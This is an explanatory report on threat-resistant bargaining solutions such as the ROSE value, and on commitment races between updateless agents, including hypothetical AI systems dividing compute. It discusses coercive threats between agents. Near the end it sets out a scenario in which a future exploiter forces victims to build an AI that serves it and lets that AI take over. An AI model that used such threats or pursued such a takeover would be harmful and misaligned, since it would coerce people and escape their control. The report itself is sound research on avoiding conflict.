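(A sixth axiom covers games with private information.) Each axiom seems harmless on its own, but together they force B to give everything to the button's owner.

To see why, suppose we first give B an extra action, "settle", which produces (10, 0) whatever A does. By the fifth axiom this can't lower B's value, and the highest total is still 10, so it can't raise A's. Next we take away A's option of leaving the button alone, which can't raise A's value either. The only remaining outcomes are (4, −6) and (10, 0), and A gets 10 more than B in both. By the second and third axioms, A's value must then be at least 10 more than B's. The values add up to 10, so A's is at least 10. Since neither change could have raised A's value, it must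 also be at least 10 in the original game. A similar argument shows that B gets at least 0.

In the Alignment Forum sequence *Unifying Bargaining*, a researcher who writes as Diffractor tried to find a solution that doesn't reward threats. Diffractor objected that anyone who follows the CoCo value has an incentive to invent ever nastier ways to hurt others, and rejected the fifth axiom. B might well pay a lot if A had no choice but to press the button, but that doesn't mean B should pay as much when A could leave it alone.

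In Chicken, having an extra option can hurt a driver. If a car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves and the car's driver gets a payoff of 5, but if the driver can steer, the opponent can reasonably ask for a more equal outcome. An updateless agent similarly distinguishes a boulder that rolls by chance from one that someone pushed.

### Starting from what each side would really do

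Diffractor first suggested allowing only disagreement points where each side plays its best response to the other, and splitting any further gains evenly. In the button game, A's best response is to leave the button alone, so the disagreement point is (5, 5) and A gains nothing from having the button. The vendors still end up with (95, 145), because it is an equilibrium for both to go to the beach.

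Diffractor proposed using a correlated equilibrium, in which the players receive recommendations from a shared random source, such as a coin toss, and neither can gain by departing from its own recommendation. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two is also a correlated equilibrium.

But a game may have many equilibria. In Chicken, (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both possible disagreement points, and so is any random mixture of the two. All of them reach the highest possible total of 6, leaving nothing more to split, so the rule doesn't determine who should yield. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to more than two players, since the value of a group then depends on whether outsiders cooperate with each other.

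A tiny change in payoffs can also more than double what A gets. Suppose pressing the button gave A 5.01 instead of 4. Pressing would then be A's best response, the disagreement point would be (5.01, −6), and an even split of the gains would give about (10.5, −0.5). At 4.99, A would get only 5. An agent that could learn to enjoy pressing the button slightly more would profit greatly, so Diffractor wanted a solution that changes gradually as payoffs change.

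### The ROSE value when only one side can act

Diffractor's next proposal is called the ROSE value, for random-order surplus extraction. It is easiest to understand when one player chooses an action and the other can only pay, as in the button game. The payer offers the actor just enough to choose the action with the highest total payoff. The actor ends up with the most it could have got by ignoring the payer altogether:

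actor's value = max U_actor,
payer's value = max(U_actor + U_payer) − max U_actor.

On its own, A can get at most 5, by not pressing the button. The highest total is 10, so the ROSE value is (5, 5), and B gives A nothing extra for not pressing it.

If A would gain from pressing the button, saying that it will press is a warning rather than a threat, in Parfit's sense. Suppose pressing gives (6, −6). A can get 6 on its own, so the ROSE value is (6, 4), and B transfers to A exactly the 1 unit that A gives up by not pressing. The CoCo value would be (11, −1). If pressing gives A 5.01, the case that caused trouble for the equilibrium rule, the ROSE value is (5.01, 4.99).

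Diffractor proved that this is the only solution for such games that meets five conditions. The players reach the highest total payoff, each gets at least what it could guarantee alone, redundant actions make no difference, and the actor never loses by having more actions. The fifth condition, threat resistance, is that the solution stays the same if the actor gains the power to destroy payoffs without lowering its own.

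The button game shows how the proof works. If A can only choose the status quo, both players get 5. Threat resistance implies that these payoffs don't change if A gains the power to destroy any amount of either player's payoff, up to some limit. Adding the button doesn't change them either, because it takes 1 unit from A and 11 from B, which A could already do with that power. Finally, we remove the power, leaving A with its original choice between the status quo and the button. Losing actions can't raise A's value above 5, and A can guarantee itself 5 by not pressing the button. So A gets 5 and B gets the other 5.

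### The ROSE value when both sides can act

If both players can act, whoever commits first may have an advantage. Diffractor's solution is to work out what would happen with each player going first and take the average. The player that goes first has the "initiative". It commits to an action, expecting the other to respond in its own interest, and pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead. If A commits to action a, it can keep

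S_A(a) = max_b(U_A + U_B) − max_b U_B,

where b ranges over B's responses. A chooses the action that makes this largest. The player without the initiative then proposes the best joint outcome in the whole game, guarantees the first player the amount it could have kept, and takes the rest. Averaging over who has the initiative gives

A's ROSE value = ½ max(U_A + U_B) + ½ (max S_A − max S_B).

This has the same form as the CoCo value, but the players compete over how much surplus each can keep rather than how far each can raise its payoff above the other's. If players randomize, the second player sees the first player's probabilities but not the result. Otherwise, the second player would always win games like matching pennies.

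In the vendors' game, suppose vendor 1 has the initiative and commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn $100 by going there too. If vendor 2 goes to the airport instead, the two earn $180 in total, so vendor 1 can guarantee vendor 2 the same $100 and keep $80. But vendor 2 can propose that vendor 1 go to the airport, which raises the total to $240. Vendor 1 still gets $80, and vendor 2 keeps the other $160.

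If vendor 2 has the initiative, it commits to the beach. Vendor 1 could earn $50 by going there too, so vendor 2 pays it enough to bring its total at the airport to $50, and keeps $190. Averaging (80, 160) and (50, 190) gives a ROSE value of (65, 175), which is less equal than the CoCo value of (95, 145). Taking away the reward for threats doesn't always favour the weaker party, because some players are in a strong position even without making threats.

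In Chicken, the driver who commits first dares and gets 5, and the other yields and gets 1. The ROSE value averages the two cases, one with each driver committing first, so each driver gets 3. This replaces the race to commit with the average result of letting a fair coin decide who commits first.

Diffractor also connects the ROSE value to Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands. Suppose each vendor thinks the fair result is the one where it has the initiative, and refuses often enough to stop the other from getting more than it would in that result. Vendor 1 then holds vendor 2 to $160, and vendor 2 holds vendor 1 to $50. These add up to $210, $30 less than they could earn together. Splitting the missing $30 evenly gives (65, 175) again.

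### The theorem on powers of destruction

Diffractor's main theorem is that, in games with any number of players who can make transfers, everyone's ROSE value stays the same when every player gains the power to destroy some of each other player's payoff. Players can use this power at no cost to themselves and alongside any action they take. The limits on how much they can destroy can be any finite size and can differ from player to player.

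In the two-player case, giving A the power to destroy 100 units of B's payoff doesn't change S_A. If A commits to an action and to using this power, the highest total the two can then reach falls by 100, but so does the most B can get by responding in its own interest, and S_A is the difference between these amounts. The power doesn't affect S_B or the highest total in the whole game either, because A has no reason to use it when responding to B or when the two cooperate. Under the CoCo value, the same power would be worth 50 units to A.

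The ROSE value also changes only gradually as payoffs change, so A's slight liking for the button no longer causes a jump. Each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee alone, and at most the highest payoff they could get in the game without transfers. Kohlberg and Neyman's regulator gets 1 unit by approving and nothing by refusing, so both limits are 1. The regulator's ROSE value is therefore 1 unit, however many people depend on the approval.

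### Threats that depend on the other side's conduct

The theorem covers only unconditional destruction, which hurts the other side no matter what that side does. Most real threats are conditional. Diffractor acknowledged that conditional threats can still benefit whoever makes them, and called the solution threat-resistant rather than threat-immune.

Suppose A can install a device that presses the button unless B pays 5 units. If A commits to the device, B gets 0 by paying and −6 by refusing. The highest total is 10 and the most B can get is 0, so S_A rises from 5 to 10. S_B stays at 5 because B can commit to paying nothing, in which case A does best not to install the device. The ROSE value is therefore (7.5, 2.5), so A gains 2.5 units from the conditional threat, although the unconditional threat gained it nothing.

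A gains half of what it demands, and the damage it threatens limits how much it can demand. B will give up as many as 11 units to avoid losing 11. A device that demanded all 11 would give a ROSE value of (10.5, −0.5), which is better for A than the CoCo value of (10, 0). Unlike the CoCo value, the ROSE value doesn't account for the 1 unit A would lose by pressing.

In reply to the general problem, Diffractor argued that the reward for a conditional threat is proportional to what the threatener obtains, not to the harm threatened, so a crueler punishment gains nothing unless the demand also rises. Diffractor added that if both sides became expert at such threats, each would get its best outcome when it had the initiative, so the result would be like tossing a coin to decide who wins outright. Both points are somewhat reassuring when the players can only demand particular actions, because the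 game then limits what the winner can get. A device that responds to payments weakens that limit by making large payments part of the game.

In the comments, Diffractor announced a new solution that seemed to avoid the problem, then found that it was still vulnerable to conditional threats. Diffractor later reported a third solution that "provably evades" them, but said it needed much more work. The comment doesn't define this third solution, so the ROSE value is the latest version that others can check.

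### The baker's problem

One reader of the proposal raised the opposite worry, that the ROSE value can leave honest people with too little. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf that a customer values at $3. He can hand it over or throw it away, and he doesn't care which. He is the actor and she can only pay, so his ROSE value is what he could get alone, which is nothing. She only needs to offer him a cent, even if the ingredients cost him $1.

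Refusing to hand over the loaf looks like a threat here, because throwing it away would hurt the customer and gain the baker nothing. But a baker who expected to be paid a cent wouldn't have baked anything. The reader suggested that the baker phone the customer before baking. If she is sure to want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50 percent chance she'll want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 if she does. An updateless customer would pay without the phone call, as in Parfit's Hitchhiker, provided the baker could predict her. Even then, the baker makes only a cent of profit.

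The baker does better if he can bind himself not to hand over the loaf unless the customer pays a price p. She is willing to pay up to $3, so he could keep up to $3 if he had the initiative, and she could keep all $3 if she had it. The ROSE value then becomes $1.50 each, which would give him a profit of 50 cents.

A's device has the same structure as this price, since A and the baker each commit to doing something the other party dislikes unless that party pays. A rule that ignored all such commitments would protect B from the device but leave the baker unable to charge a price, while a rule that respected them all would reward A. The two cases seem to differ in what would have happened if no payment had been expected. A would have left B alone, but the baker wouldn't have baked the bread. The ROSE value doesn't distinguish the two cases if the game begins after the baking.

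### Several solutions in one game

When players can transfer payoffs freely, every game has exactly one ROSE value. If a unit of payoff isn't worth the same to both players, or they can't pay each other, Diffractor introduces an imaginary currency. The players use an exchange rate to convert their payoffs into this currency, calculate their ROSE values in it, and convert the result back. They usually can't reach this result without real transfers. A ROSE point is an outcome they can reach that matches the ROSE values at its own exchange rate.

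When the two AI systems divide 10 units of computing time, of which the second can use at most 5, the first system's favourite division is (10, 0) and the second's is (5, 5). The ROSE point is halfway between, at (7.5, 2.5). Diffractor showed that ROSE points are always at least as good for both sides as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome. The Nash solution, (5, 5), is worse for the first system than the coin toss.

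The ROSE point also stays the same if someone makes disagreement worse. Suppose the first system could threaten the second with a loss of 8 units, moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (0, −8). The Nash solution would move from (5, 5) to (9, 1), while the ROSE point would stay at (7.5, 2.5). The disagreement point affects the ROSE point only by limiting what each side can ask before the other walks away.

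Some games, however, have several ROSE points, and the players may disagree about which to choose. Diffractor suggested treating that disagreement as a new bargaining problem, finding a ROSE point for it, and repeating this as many times as necessary. Each round should raise what both sides are guaranteed if the next one fails, so they would soon be arguing over tiny amounts. John Harsanyi had proposed something similar for the corresponding problem with the CoCo value.

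Diffractor hadn't proved that the process works, and readers raised two objections. The first was that the same points might still be solutions in the next round, so the players would make no progress. The second was that a stubborn player could threaten to destroy everything over a tiny remaining difference. Diffractor replied to the second that nobody can stop an opponent from being stubborn, but an agent can refuse often enough that the opponent doesn't gain by it.

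### More than two players

Extending the ROSE value to groups was difficult. The standard method uses the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds to the group's total over all possible orders of joining. Diffractor first calculated each group's worth by treating the group and everyone else as two large players and finding their ROSE values.

This method fails in an example with a bomb in a shared house. Diffractor treats the bomb as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so it explodes unless someone puts in a dollar. The housemates value the house at far more than that. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, but the method gives it only −1/3 with two housemates and −0.8 with nine, because most groups are worse off if they include the bomb and have to compensate it for not exploding. The bomb therefore explodes, and the housemates lose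 the house over a shortfall of less than a dollar.

Diffractor's solution is to put all the players in a random order of initiative. The first player works out how much it could keep after paying the others just enough to cooperate. Each later player joins those before it, guarantees them what they could already keep, and takes whatever it adds. If M_k is the most that the first k players can keep, player k gets

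M_k − M_{k−1}.

The full definition of the ROSE value averages over every order, which is where the name comes from. The bomb now gets exactly 0, so the housemates pay the dollar and keep the house.

ROSE values are hard to compute because the number of possible orders grows very quickly, reaching more than 3.6 million with ten players. Sampling orders at random would help, but Diffractor knew of no efficient way to calculate the payoffs for even a single order. ROSE values always exist when players can make transfers, but Diffractor couldn't prove that every game without transfers has a ROSE point. The proof works only if players who don't count in the currency receive something for the help they can offer others, and under the ROSE value they may receive nothing.

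### What if agents reject every fair solution?

A better standard helps only if both sides adopt it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that agents can coordinate fairly easily in symmetric games, where an equal outcome stands out. In asymmetric games, several outcomes may look fair, and agents in a commitment race can't simply agree on a standard before they commit. He sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to develop bargaining methods similar enough to produce compatible demands.

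The ROSE value may even increase the loss from such a clash. It gives the two AI systems a third possible split, (7.5, 2.5), in addition to (5, 5) and (6.67, 3.33). Suppose the first system adopts the ROSE point while the second still considers the Nash solution fair. When the first system asks for 7.5, the second accepts just under two-thirds of the time, so they lose a third of the computing time on average. If the first system asked for 6.67 instead, they would lose only a quarter.

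An agent may also have a reason to reject every symmetric solution, meaning any solution that doesn't depend on which side is which. Suppose two identical agents divide 10 units, so that any symmetric solution gives them 5 each. If one of them thinks the other will give in more than 5/9 of the time, it expects to get more on average by insisting on 9. Better axioms don't change this calculation, because the agent already knows the fair solution and expects to do better by ignoring it.

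## Do two updateless agents avoid the race?

An updateless agent can make this calculation too. Insisting on 9 units is one of the policies it compares, and that policy ranks first if the agent's prior is that others will usually give in. So how updateless agents resist threats doesn't determine how they will treat each other.

### Why they might not race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races arise only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. He would respond with proportional refusal, so that nobody gains by committing early to a greedy demand. He expects the correct version of this reasoning to cover every case, not just the Ultimatum game.

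He began his work on decision theory because of a similar doubt about the prisoner's dilemma. He didn't believe that two perfectly rational agents with common knowledge of each other had to defect. He recommends being equally suspicious of any theory in which the agent that commits first in logical time gets $9, especially if that agent has less computing power.

Yudkowsky also denies that information can harm an updateless agent, because such an agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted. It has no reason to stay ignorant unless someone punishes it for knowing things, and anyone who does that should end up worse off. On this view, a driver can safely watch the other car, because her policy already settles how she will respond if its steering wheel is missing.

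Others add that an updateless agent can decide late what it would have committed to early. The agent's possible lives form a tree, with a branch for everything it might observe or do. Planning for the whole tree in advance would be ideal but is far too much work. Instead, the agent can wait to see which branch it is on, then work out what the best overall plan would have had it do there. It gets the benefit of an early commitment while using the intelligence it has by then, although other agents may find it harder to predict.

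Kokotajlo doubts that anyone knows how to do this last step. The agent has to imagine itself before the situation arose but with its current intelligence, much of which consists of things it has learned since. If the imagined self knows that threats are common, it may plan to give in, and others will bully it. If it knows too little, it will make commitments that later look stupid. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

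### Back to simultaneous Chicken

DiGiovanni grants, for the sake of argument, that an agent can decide late in this way and that others will believe it. He thinks two such agents would still end up playing Chicken simultaneously. Each would refuse to let its demand depend on the other's, because that dependence would reduce its bargaining power.

Suppose each agent's prior gives a probability of 0.8 to the other yielding. With the same payoffs as before,

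daring is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3,

yielding is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

Both agents adopt a policy of daring, and both get −5. Even if they learn each other's policies before they meet, neither changes its own, because each still judges its policy by its prior. An agent that updated on the other's policy would have yielded and got 1.

Both agents have priors that are wrong about the opponent they meet but may be right about agents in general. If 80 percent of agents yield and 20 percent dare, daring is the better policy for each agent, and two darers meet and crash in 4 percent of encounters. If agents kept switching to whichever policy did better, the population would settle at the mixed equilibrium, with even more crashes. Accurate beliefs about the population therefore don't prevent crashes.

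The agents have a better way to avoid the race if they reason alike and know it. Suppose each assigns probability c to the other making the same choice because it follows the same reasoning, and otherwise expects the other to yield with probability 0.8. Daring is then worth 3 − 8c and yielding is worth 2.6 + 0.4c, so yielding is better once c exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent.

Chicken is unusually favourable to this argument because a crash is so bad. Suppose instead that two agents are dividing 10 units, and each thinks the other would give in to a demand for 9 with probability 0.8 unless it makes the same demand. Demanding 9 is worth 7.2 × (1 − c), and an even split is worth 5, so the even split looks better only to an agent that thinks c is above about 31 percent. DiGiovanni sees no compelling reason to expect a strong enough link between an AI system's decisions and those of the opponents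 it will face.

He also objects to using the prisoner's dilemma as a model for bargaining. Even there, agents that choose programs to play for them can disagree about how to cooperate. With Topper's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 7, mutual defection gives each 4, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other gets 1. A player could submit a program that cooperates only if a biased coin is tossed, with the program defecting just under half the time and the other player always cooperating. The first player would average almost 8.5 and the other slightly more than 4. The other player does better by accepting these terms than by defecting, so a player may race to submit such a program first.

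### Learning and strategic advantage

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, describes the problem as a trade-off. If an agent lets its actions depend on a piece of information, it can adapt to what it learns, but anyone who can influence that information gains some power over the agent. If the agent ignores the information, it keeps its strategic advantage but may act on a mistaken belief. Soto agrees with Yudkowsky that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. But the agent's prior has to determine which future actions depend on which facts, and a different prior may give a different answer.

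To see this in Chicken, suppose there are two kinds of opponent. Readers predict the agent's policy and make the best response to it, while fixed darers always dare. The agent sees the opponent's move before making its own and considers three policies:

- Adapt: dare if the opponent yields, and yield if the opponent dares.
- Resist: yield if the opponent yields, and yield just under 80 percent of the time if the opponent dares.
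- Always dare.

The second is proportional refusal applied to Chicken. The table shows the agent's average payoff.

| Share of readers | Adapt | Resist | Always dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.44 | −3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.68 | 4 |

Adapting is best if fewer than 37.5 percent of opponents are readers, resisting is best between 37.5 and about 71 percent, and always daring is best above that. So Yudkowsky's approach is the right policy for some priors, but an agent that expects almost all its opponents to be readers should always dare. If two agents each expect 90 percent of opponents to be readers, both always dare, and they crash.

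In Kokotajlo's terms, updateless agents can still be both bullies and cowards. Based on their priors, they bully agents who will probably give in, and they yield to commitments that others have probably already made.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski explains why agents that follow UDT, Dai's updateless decision theory, end up in a race. An updateless agent has an advantage over one that updates, because the other has to respond to its policy. It therefore wants the option of moving first in every game. When two updateless agents meet, each wants to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own and choose the policy that best exploits this, but it must do so without updating on what it finds. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing a single act, so the agents face a harder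 problem with less time to think.

Demski compares this to a veil of ignorance, the idea in moral philosophy that people should choose rules without knowing their own position. An updateless agent can coordinate with the versions of itself that might have made different observations, because they share a prior. Two separate agents may have different priors, and neither can learn the other's prior while reasoning only from its own. People share many assumptions largely because they have long learned from the same world.

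Coordination therefore seems to require some learning. In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game repeatedly, in reality or in their imaginations. Demski infers that updateless agents will have to do some updating to predict each other. But updating isn't enough, because repeated play allows many equilibria, including very bad ones.

### Thinking counts as learning

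Thinking for a long time before observing anyone may not let an agent avoid the trade-off, because it can also lose its strategic advantage through calculation. Soto replaces the coin in Counterfactual Mugging with the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $1,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that considers even and odd equally likely values a policy of paying at $450, as before. If it then calculates that the digit is even and acts on this, it refuses to pay.

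Thinking about what an opponent will do is a rough way of simulating it. Merely working out the incentives in a game may convince an agent that its opponent will dare. If the agent expects that thinking further will make it yield, it has a reason to commit now.

Committing early is risky because the agent's first beliefs may be poor. Demski considered logical induction the best available theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted, but it gives essentially no guarantees about the quality of beliefs after a short time. An agent that had to choose a policy quickly would at least need to know how unreliable its beliefs were, so that it could choose to wait.

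Soto argues that functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't avoid the problem because it needs a prior about how computations affect one another. If that prior recommends committing without further thought, an FDT agent will do so. An agent also can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, opponents can influence the decision as before, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't really using the information.

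### Does the other side respond to your policy?

Proportional refusal removes the reward for greed when the other side chooses its best response to the responder's policy. Soto points out that the other side can also refuse to adapt. Suppose a responder thinks an even split of 10 units is fair, while a proposer thinks it deserves 6 and won't change its demand. The responder averages 3.33 units if it keeps its own standard, but would get 4 if it adopted the proposer's.

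The proposer can strengthen this incentive by punishing anyone whose standard differs from its own. Each side then gives the other a reason to change its standard. If neither changes, they lose at least a sixth of the units. Soto thinks an agent has to choose between influencing the other side and responding to it, and that its early beliefs will affect which option looks better.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the most strategically sophisticated player wins. He expects that sufficiently intelligent agents would neither reward an opponent for being more sophisticated nor be tempted to exploit a less sophisticated one. If an opponent tried to win by reasoning one level higher, he would not change his behaviour, however sophisticated the opponent was.

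Soto agrees that superintelligent agents could behave like this, but asks why most would. The principle that nobody should gain from extra sophistication is itself a standard of fairness, and agents may disagree about it as they do about shares. He adds that the agent who holds firm also loses something.

DiGiovanni makes a related objection. Even if all fair-minded agents had the same standard, an agent that used proportional refusal couldn't count on its opponents to make fair demands. They might do so if they had seen its policy before committing to their own, or if their decision procedures were so similar to the agent's that they chose the same policy, but he doesn't think either can be taken for granted. An opponent may make a harsh commitment because it reasoned, just like the fair agent, that compromising would weaken its position.

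Kokotajlo replies that no opponent can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, because nobody profits from threatening it. DiGiovanni accepts this but considers it trivial. The agent may still suffer badly if opponents have already committed to hurting anyone who refuses.

Soto thinks it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily. He thinks it is reasonable to expect superintelligent agents to find solutions that people have missed when a task's difficulty is fixed, as in beating a human at the board game Go. But beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve. Bargaining may be more like that, since smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a larger share.

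### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent may make a bad commitment because it never thought of some important possibility. The post *open minded updatelessness* suggests a way to correct this. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had if it had known about the possibility from the start. It then follows the best policy according to this revised prior. It still doesn't update the prior on its observations.

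In the post's example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and knows how she will respond. A normal predictor yields if Alice would dare no matter what it did, and dares if she would yield in response. A "crazy" predictor always dares. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor yields, −1 if she yields to a predictor who dares, and −10 if they crash. If p is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring has an expected value of −10p, while yielding whenever the predictor dares has an expected value of −1. She should therefore yield if p is above 1/10.

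Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to dare in every case, expecting the predictor to yield, but the predictor dares. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she would have given to the predictor being crazy. She yields if p is 1/2 but still dares if p is 5 percent, even though a normal predictor would not have dared against that policy.

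Normal predictors can exploit this openness. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will yield once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can dare in order to make her think of them, leaving her with −1 instead of 0. The post shows that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and avoid this exploitation, and it recommends following the revised prior. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them the same probability, she would have yielded anyway, and normal predictors would have exploited that too.

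Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the race starts again, because if one agent can change another's prior by making a surprising threat, it has a reason to commit to such threats early. A defender of the proposal answered that others gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. This seems true, but such knowledge can still lower the agent's payoff, as it does for Alice. Kokotajlo thought ignoring observations while continuing to reason might at least reduce the problem.

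DiGiovanni thinks open-mindedness would help an agent that made an incompatible demand only because it hadn't considered another fair solution. For example, one of Kokotajlo's two AI systems might never have heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Open-mindedness doesn't help if both systems know all the solutions and their priors still lead them to insist on different ones.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

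Another proposal is for an agent to ignore its observations when choosing a policy but use everything it works out by reasoning. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking, so it wouldn't rush into commitments before it understood them. It would still pay in the ordinary Counterfactual Mugging. It would refuse in the version that replaces the coin flip with a digit of pi, but supporters of the proposal doubt that such cases are common. Demski was also inclined to treat observations and mathematical facts differently, but he was uncomfortable doing so because he suspected that there was no clean division between them.

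The earlier example of programs A and B shows that observations can be hard to separate from computations. A observes B's source code, then computes from it that B will demand 9 units. If A updates on that computation and treats B's demand as fixed, it accepts 1 unit. B could therefore get 9 units by showing A its code instead of stating its demand.

Soto raises both problems. Even if everyone agreed on how to separate observations from computations, he would want to update on computations only if he were confident that others wouldn't exploit him for doing so. Agents that ignored computations as well as observations would have the same advantage over him that an updateless agent has over one that updates.

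### Postponing dangerous thoughts

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could keep learning but avoid thinking in detail about its opponents. It could bind itself to study cooperation and commitment races first, and to consider what hostile agents might commit to only after adopting a good bargaining strategy. Human designers could also leave the choice of strategy to more capable systems.

The system would need to recognise dangerous thoughts before having them. Soto thinks agents may learn that whole areas of thought are usually safe, and he expects this to be true of most strategic reasoning. But an agent has to make this judgment early, when its beliefs may be wrong. Even if two agents both wait, they may settle on incompatible strategies.

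An agent could also commit to a procedure instead of a demand. It might promise that when it meets another agent, the two will agree on a model of the world, using everything they know by then, and apply a bargaining solution to it. This lets the agent commit early without fixing its beliefs. It still has to choose which solutions and procedures to accept, and might reject a reasonable one it hadn't thought of. Kokotajlo thought the idea might be sound but wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, since other commitments that once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

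### A claimed solution from 2025

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is no urgent deadline for committing. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent that refuses to simulate its opponent can think for as long as it needs, provided it commits before it looks at its opponent and before its reasoning takes too much compute for others to simulate. If both sides do this, neither can gain by threatening the other, and each has a reason to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

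The post adds a rule to keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. Suppose two agents each demand 51 percent of a pie. They start with half each, and each destroys whatever the other has above the 49 percent that its own demand leaves over. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51. This destruction lowers both shares further, so the final share x satisfies

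x = 49 − ½(51 − x),

which gives 47 percent each. The overlap of 2 points costs them 6 percent of the pie. If both demanded 70 percent, each would leave the other only 30 percent, and the same rule would destroy the whole pie.

The extra punishment is meant to discourage bluffing. If the agents destroyed only what exceeded 49 percent, one could demand 70 percent, hoping the other would give in, and still keep 49 percent if it didn't.

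On 13 April 2025, the post's author gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, with the doubt being that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, a status note reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that had bound itself to a harsh demand without knowing about the exception. The exception would help the agent against such opponents without encouraging anyone else to imitate them.

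If an opponent's demand doesn't depend at all on the agent's policy, then r is 1 in the break-even condition for refusing threats, and giving in is the better policy. But if agents make this exception, an opponent that commits in ignorance does better than one that thinks carefully, which brings back the race.

A commenter suggested refusing anyway, to punish the earlier decision to become inflexible. If many inflexible opponents come from agents that hoped to profit by hiding their origins, others will start to suspect all inflexible opponents. The post's author thought this might be right, but only if the refusal influences simpler agents that can't simulate the agent refusing. After the correction, the author claimed only that the destruction rule could limit the damage when commitments overlap slightly.

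### How hard is the problem?

Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He has thought about them on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says others got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even informally. He thinks the best anyone can do may be to race as cleverly as possible, or to mix racing with trade and cooperation. He therefore regards commitment races as a fundamental challenge to decision theory, as well as the practical problem of getting AI systems to behave well.

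Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he can't resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have and ruling out proposals that lacked them. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Proportional refusal shows that an agent can remove the reward for greed in a simple game, but nobody in the debate claims to have a complete theory for agents with different priors and standards.

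Kokotajlo also suspects that no simple decision rule will do well among many different agents that can learn about each other and modify themselves. He suggests alternatives, such as asking how a wise and virtuous person would act or studying how cultures with binding oaths kept the peace. He describes the situation as messy but not necessarily grim. He expects realistic agents to have learned or evolved defences against exploitation, and an agent that understands this has less reason to threaten them.

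Dai thinks this is too optimistic. People often give in to threats, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may do the same, or worse, since future threats could be unlike anything in human experience. Kokotajlo agrees that systems that defer to people would be about as good at resisting threats as people are, and he considers the risk unacceptably high. But he notes that governments keep kidnapping rare in most countries, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. Dai replies that exploitation could become much worse than it is today. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent rebellion, whereas a future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system that serves the exploiter and let that system take over.

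## Do commitment devices help when updateless agents already hold power?

Suppose the most powerful agents (incumbents) are updateless, and a weaker agent that follows causal decision theory (a newcomer) arrives later with a commitment device. Incumbents don't need a device to bind them, because they already act as they would have committed to act. But they may still need a way to show this to others. DiGiovanni points out that others may not believe an agent is updateless, since updating works well for most decisions and they would expect it by default. An incumbent could try to convince them by publishing its source code.

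Researchers don't seem to have analysed this situation directly, so the four cases below are this report's own illustrations, worked out from the threat game, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

### Threatening an agent that refuses

In the first case, the newcomer knows that the incumbent refuses threats. The newcomer has the punishing machine from the threat game and could demand 6 of the incumbent's 10 units. But it expects a refusal and would lose 1 unit by punishing, so it leaves the machine off. Against another causal decision theorist, it would gain 6 units by using the same machine.

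The incumbent's policy of refusing threats protects only the incumbent. The newcomer can still use its commitment device against weaker agents that give in to threats, and the device remains fully effective against them.

In the second case, the newcomer wrongly thinks there is an even chance that the incumbent will pay. By that estimate, binding itself is worth 2.5 units on average, so it switches on the machine and makes its demand. The incumbent refuses, and the machine punishes it. The newcomer loses 1 unit and the incumbent loses 8, for a total loss of 9. Without the machine, the newcomer would have backed down and neither would have lost anything.

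The damage from such mistakes depends on how common refusers are. Suppose newcomers can't tell incumbents from agents that pay, but know the share of each.

| Share of targets that refuse | Newcomer threatens? | Newcomer averages | Target averages | Units destroyed per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | Yes | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 90% | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |

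If every target gives in, threats transfer units from targets to threateners and destroy nothing. As refusers become more common, threats destroy more, until refusers exceed 6/7 of all targets and newcomers stop threatening. A world with some updateless agents can therefore lose more from commitment devices than a world with none, unless newcomers can recognise the agents that will refuse.

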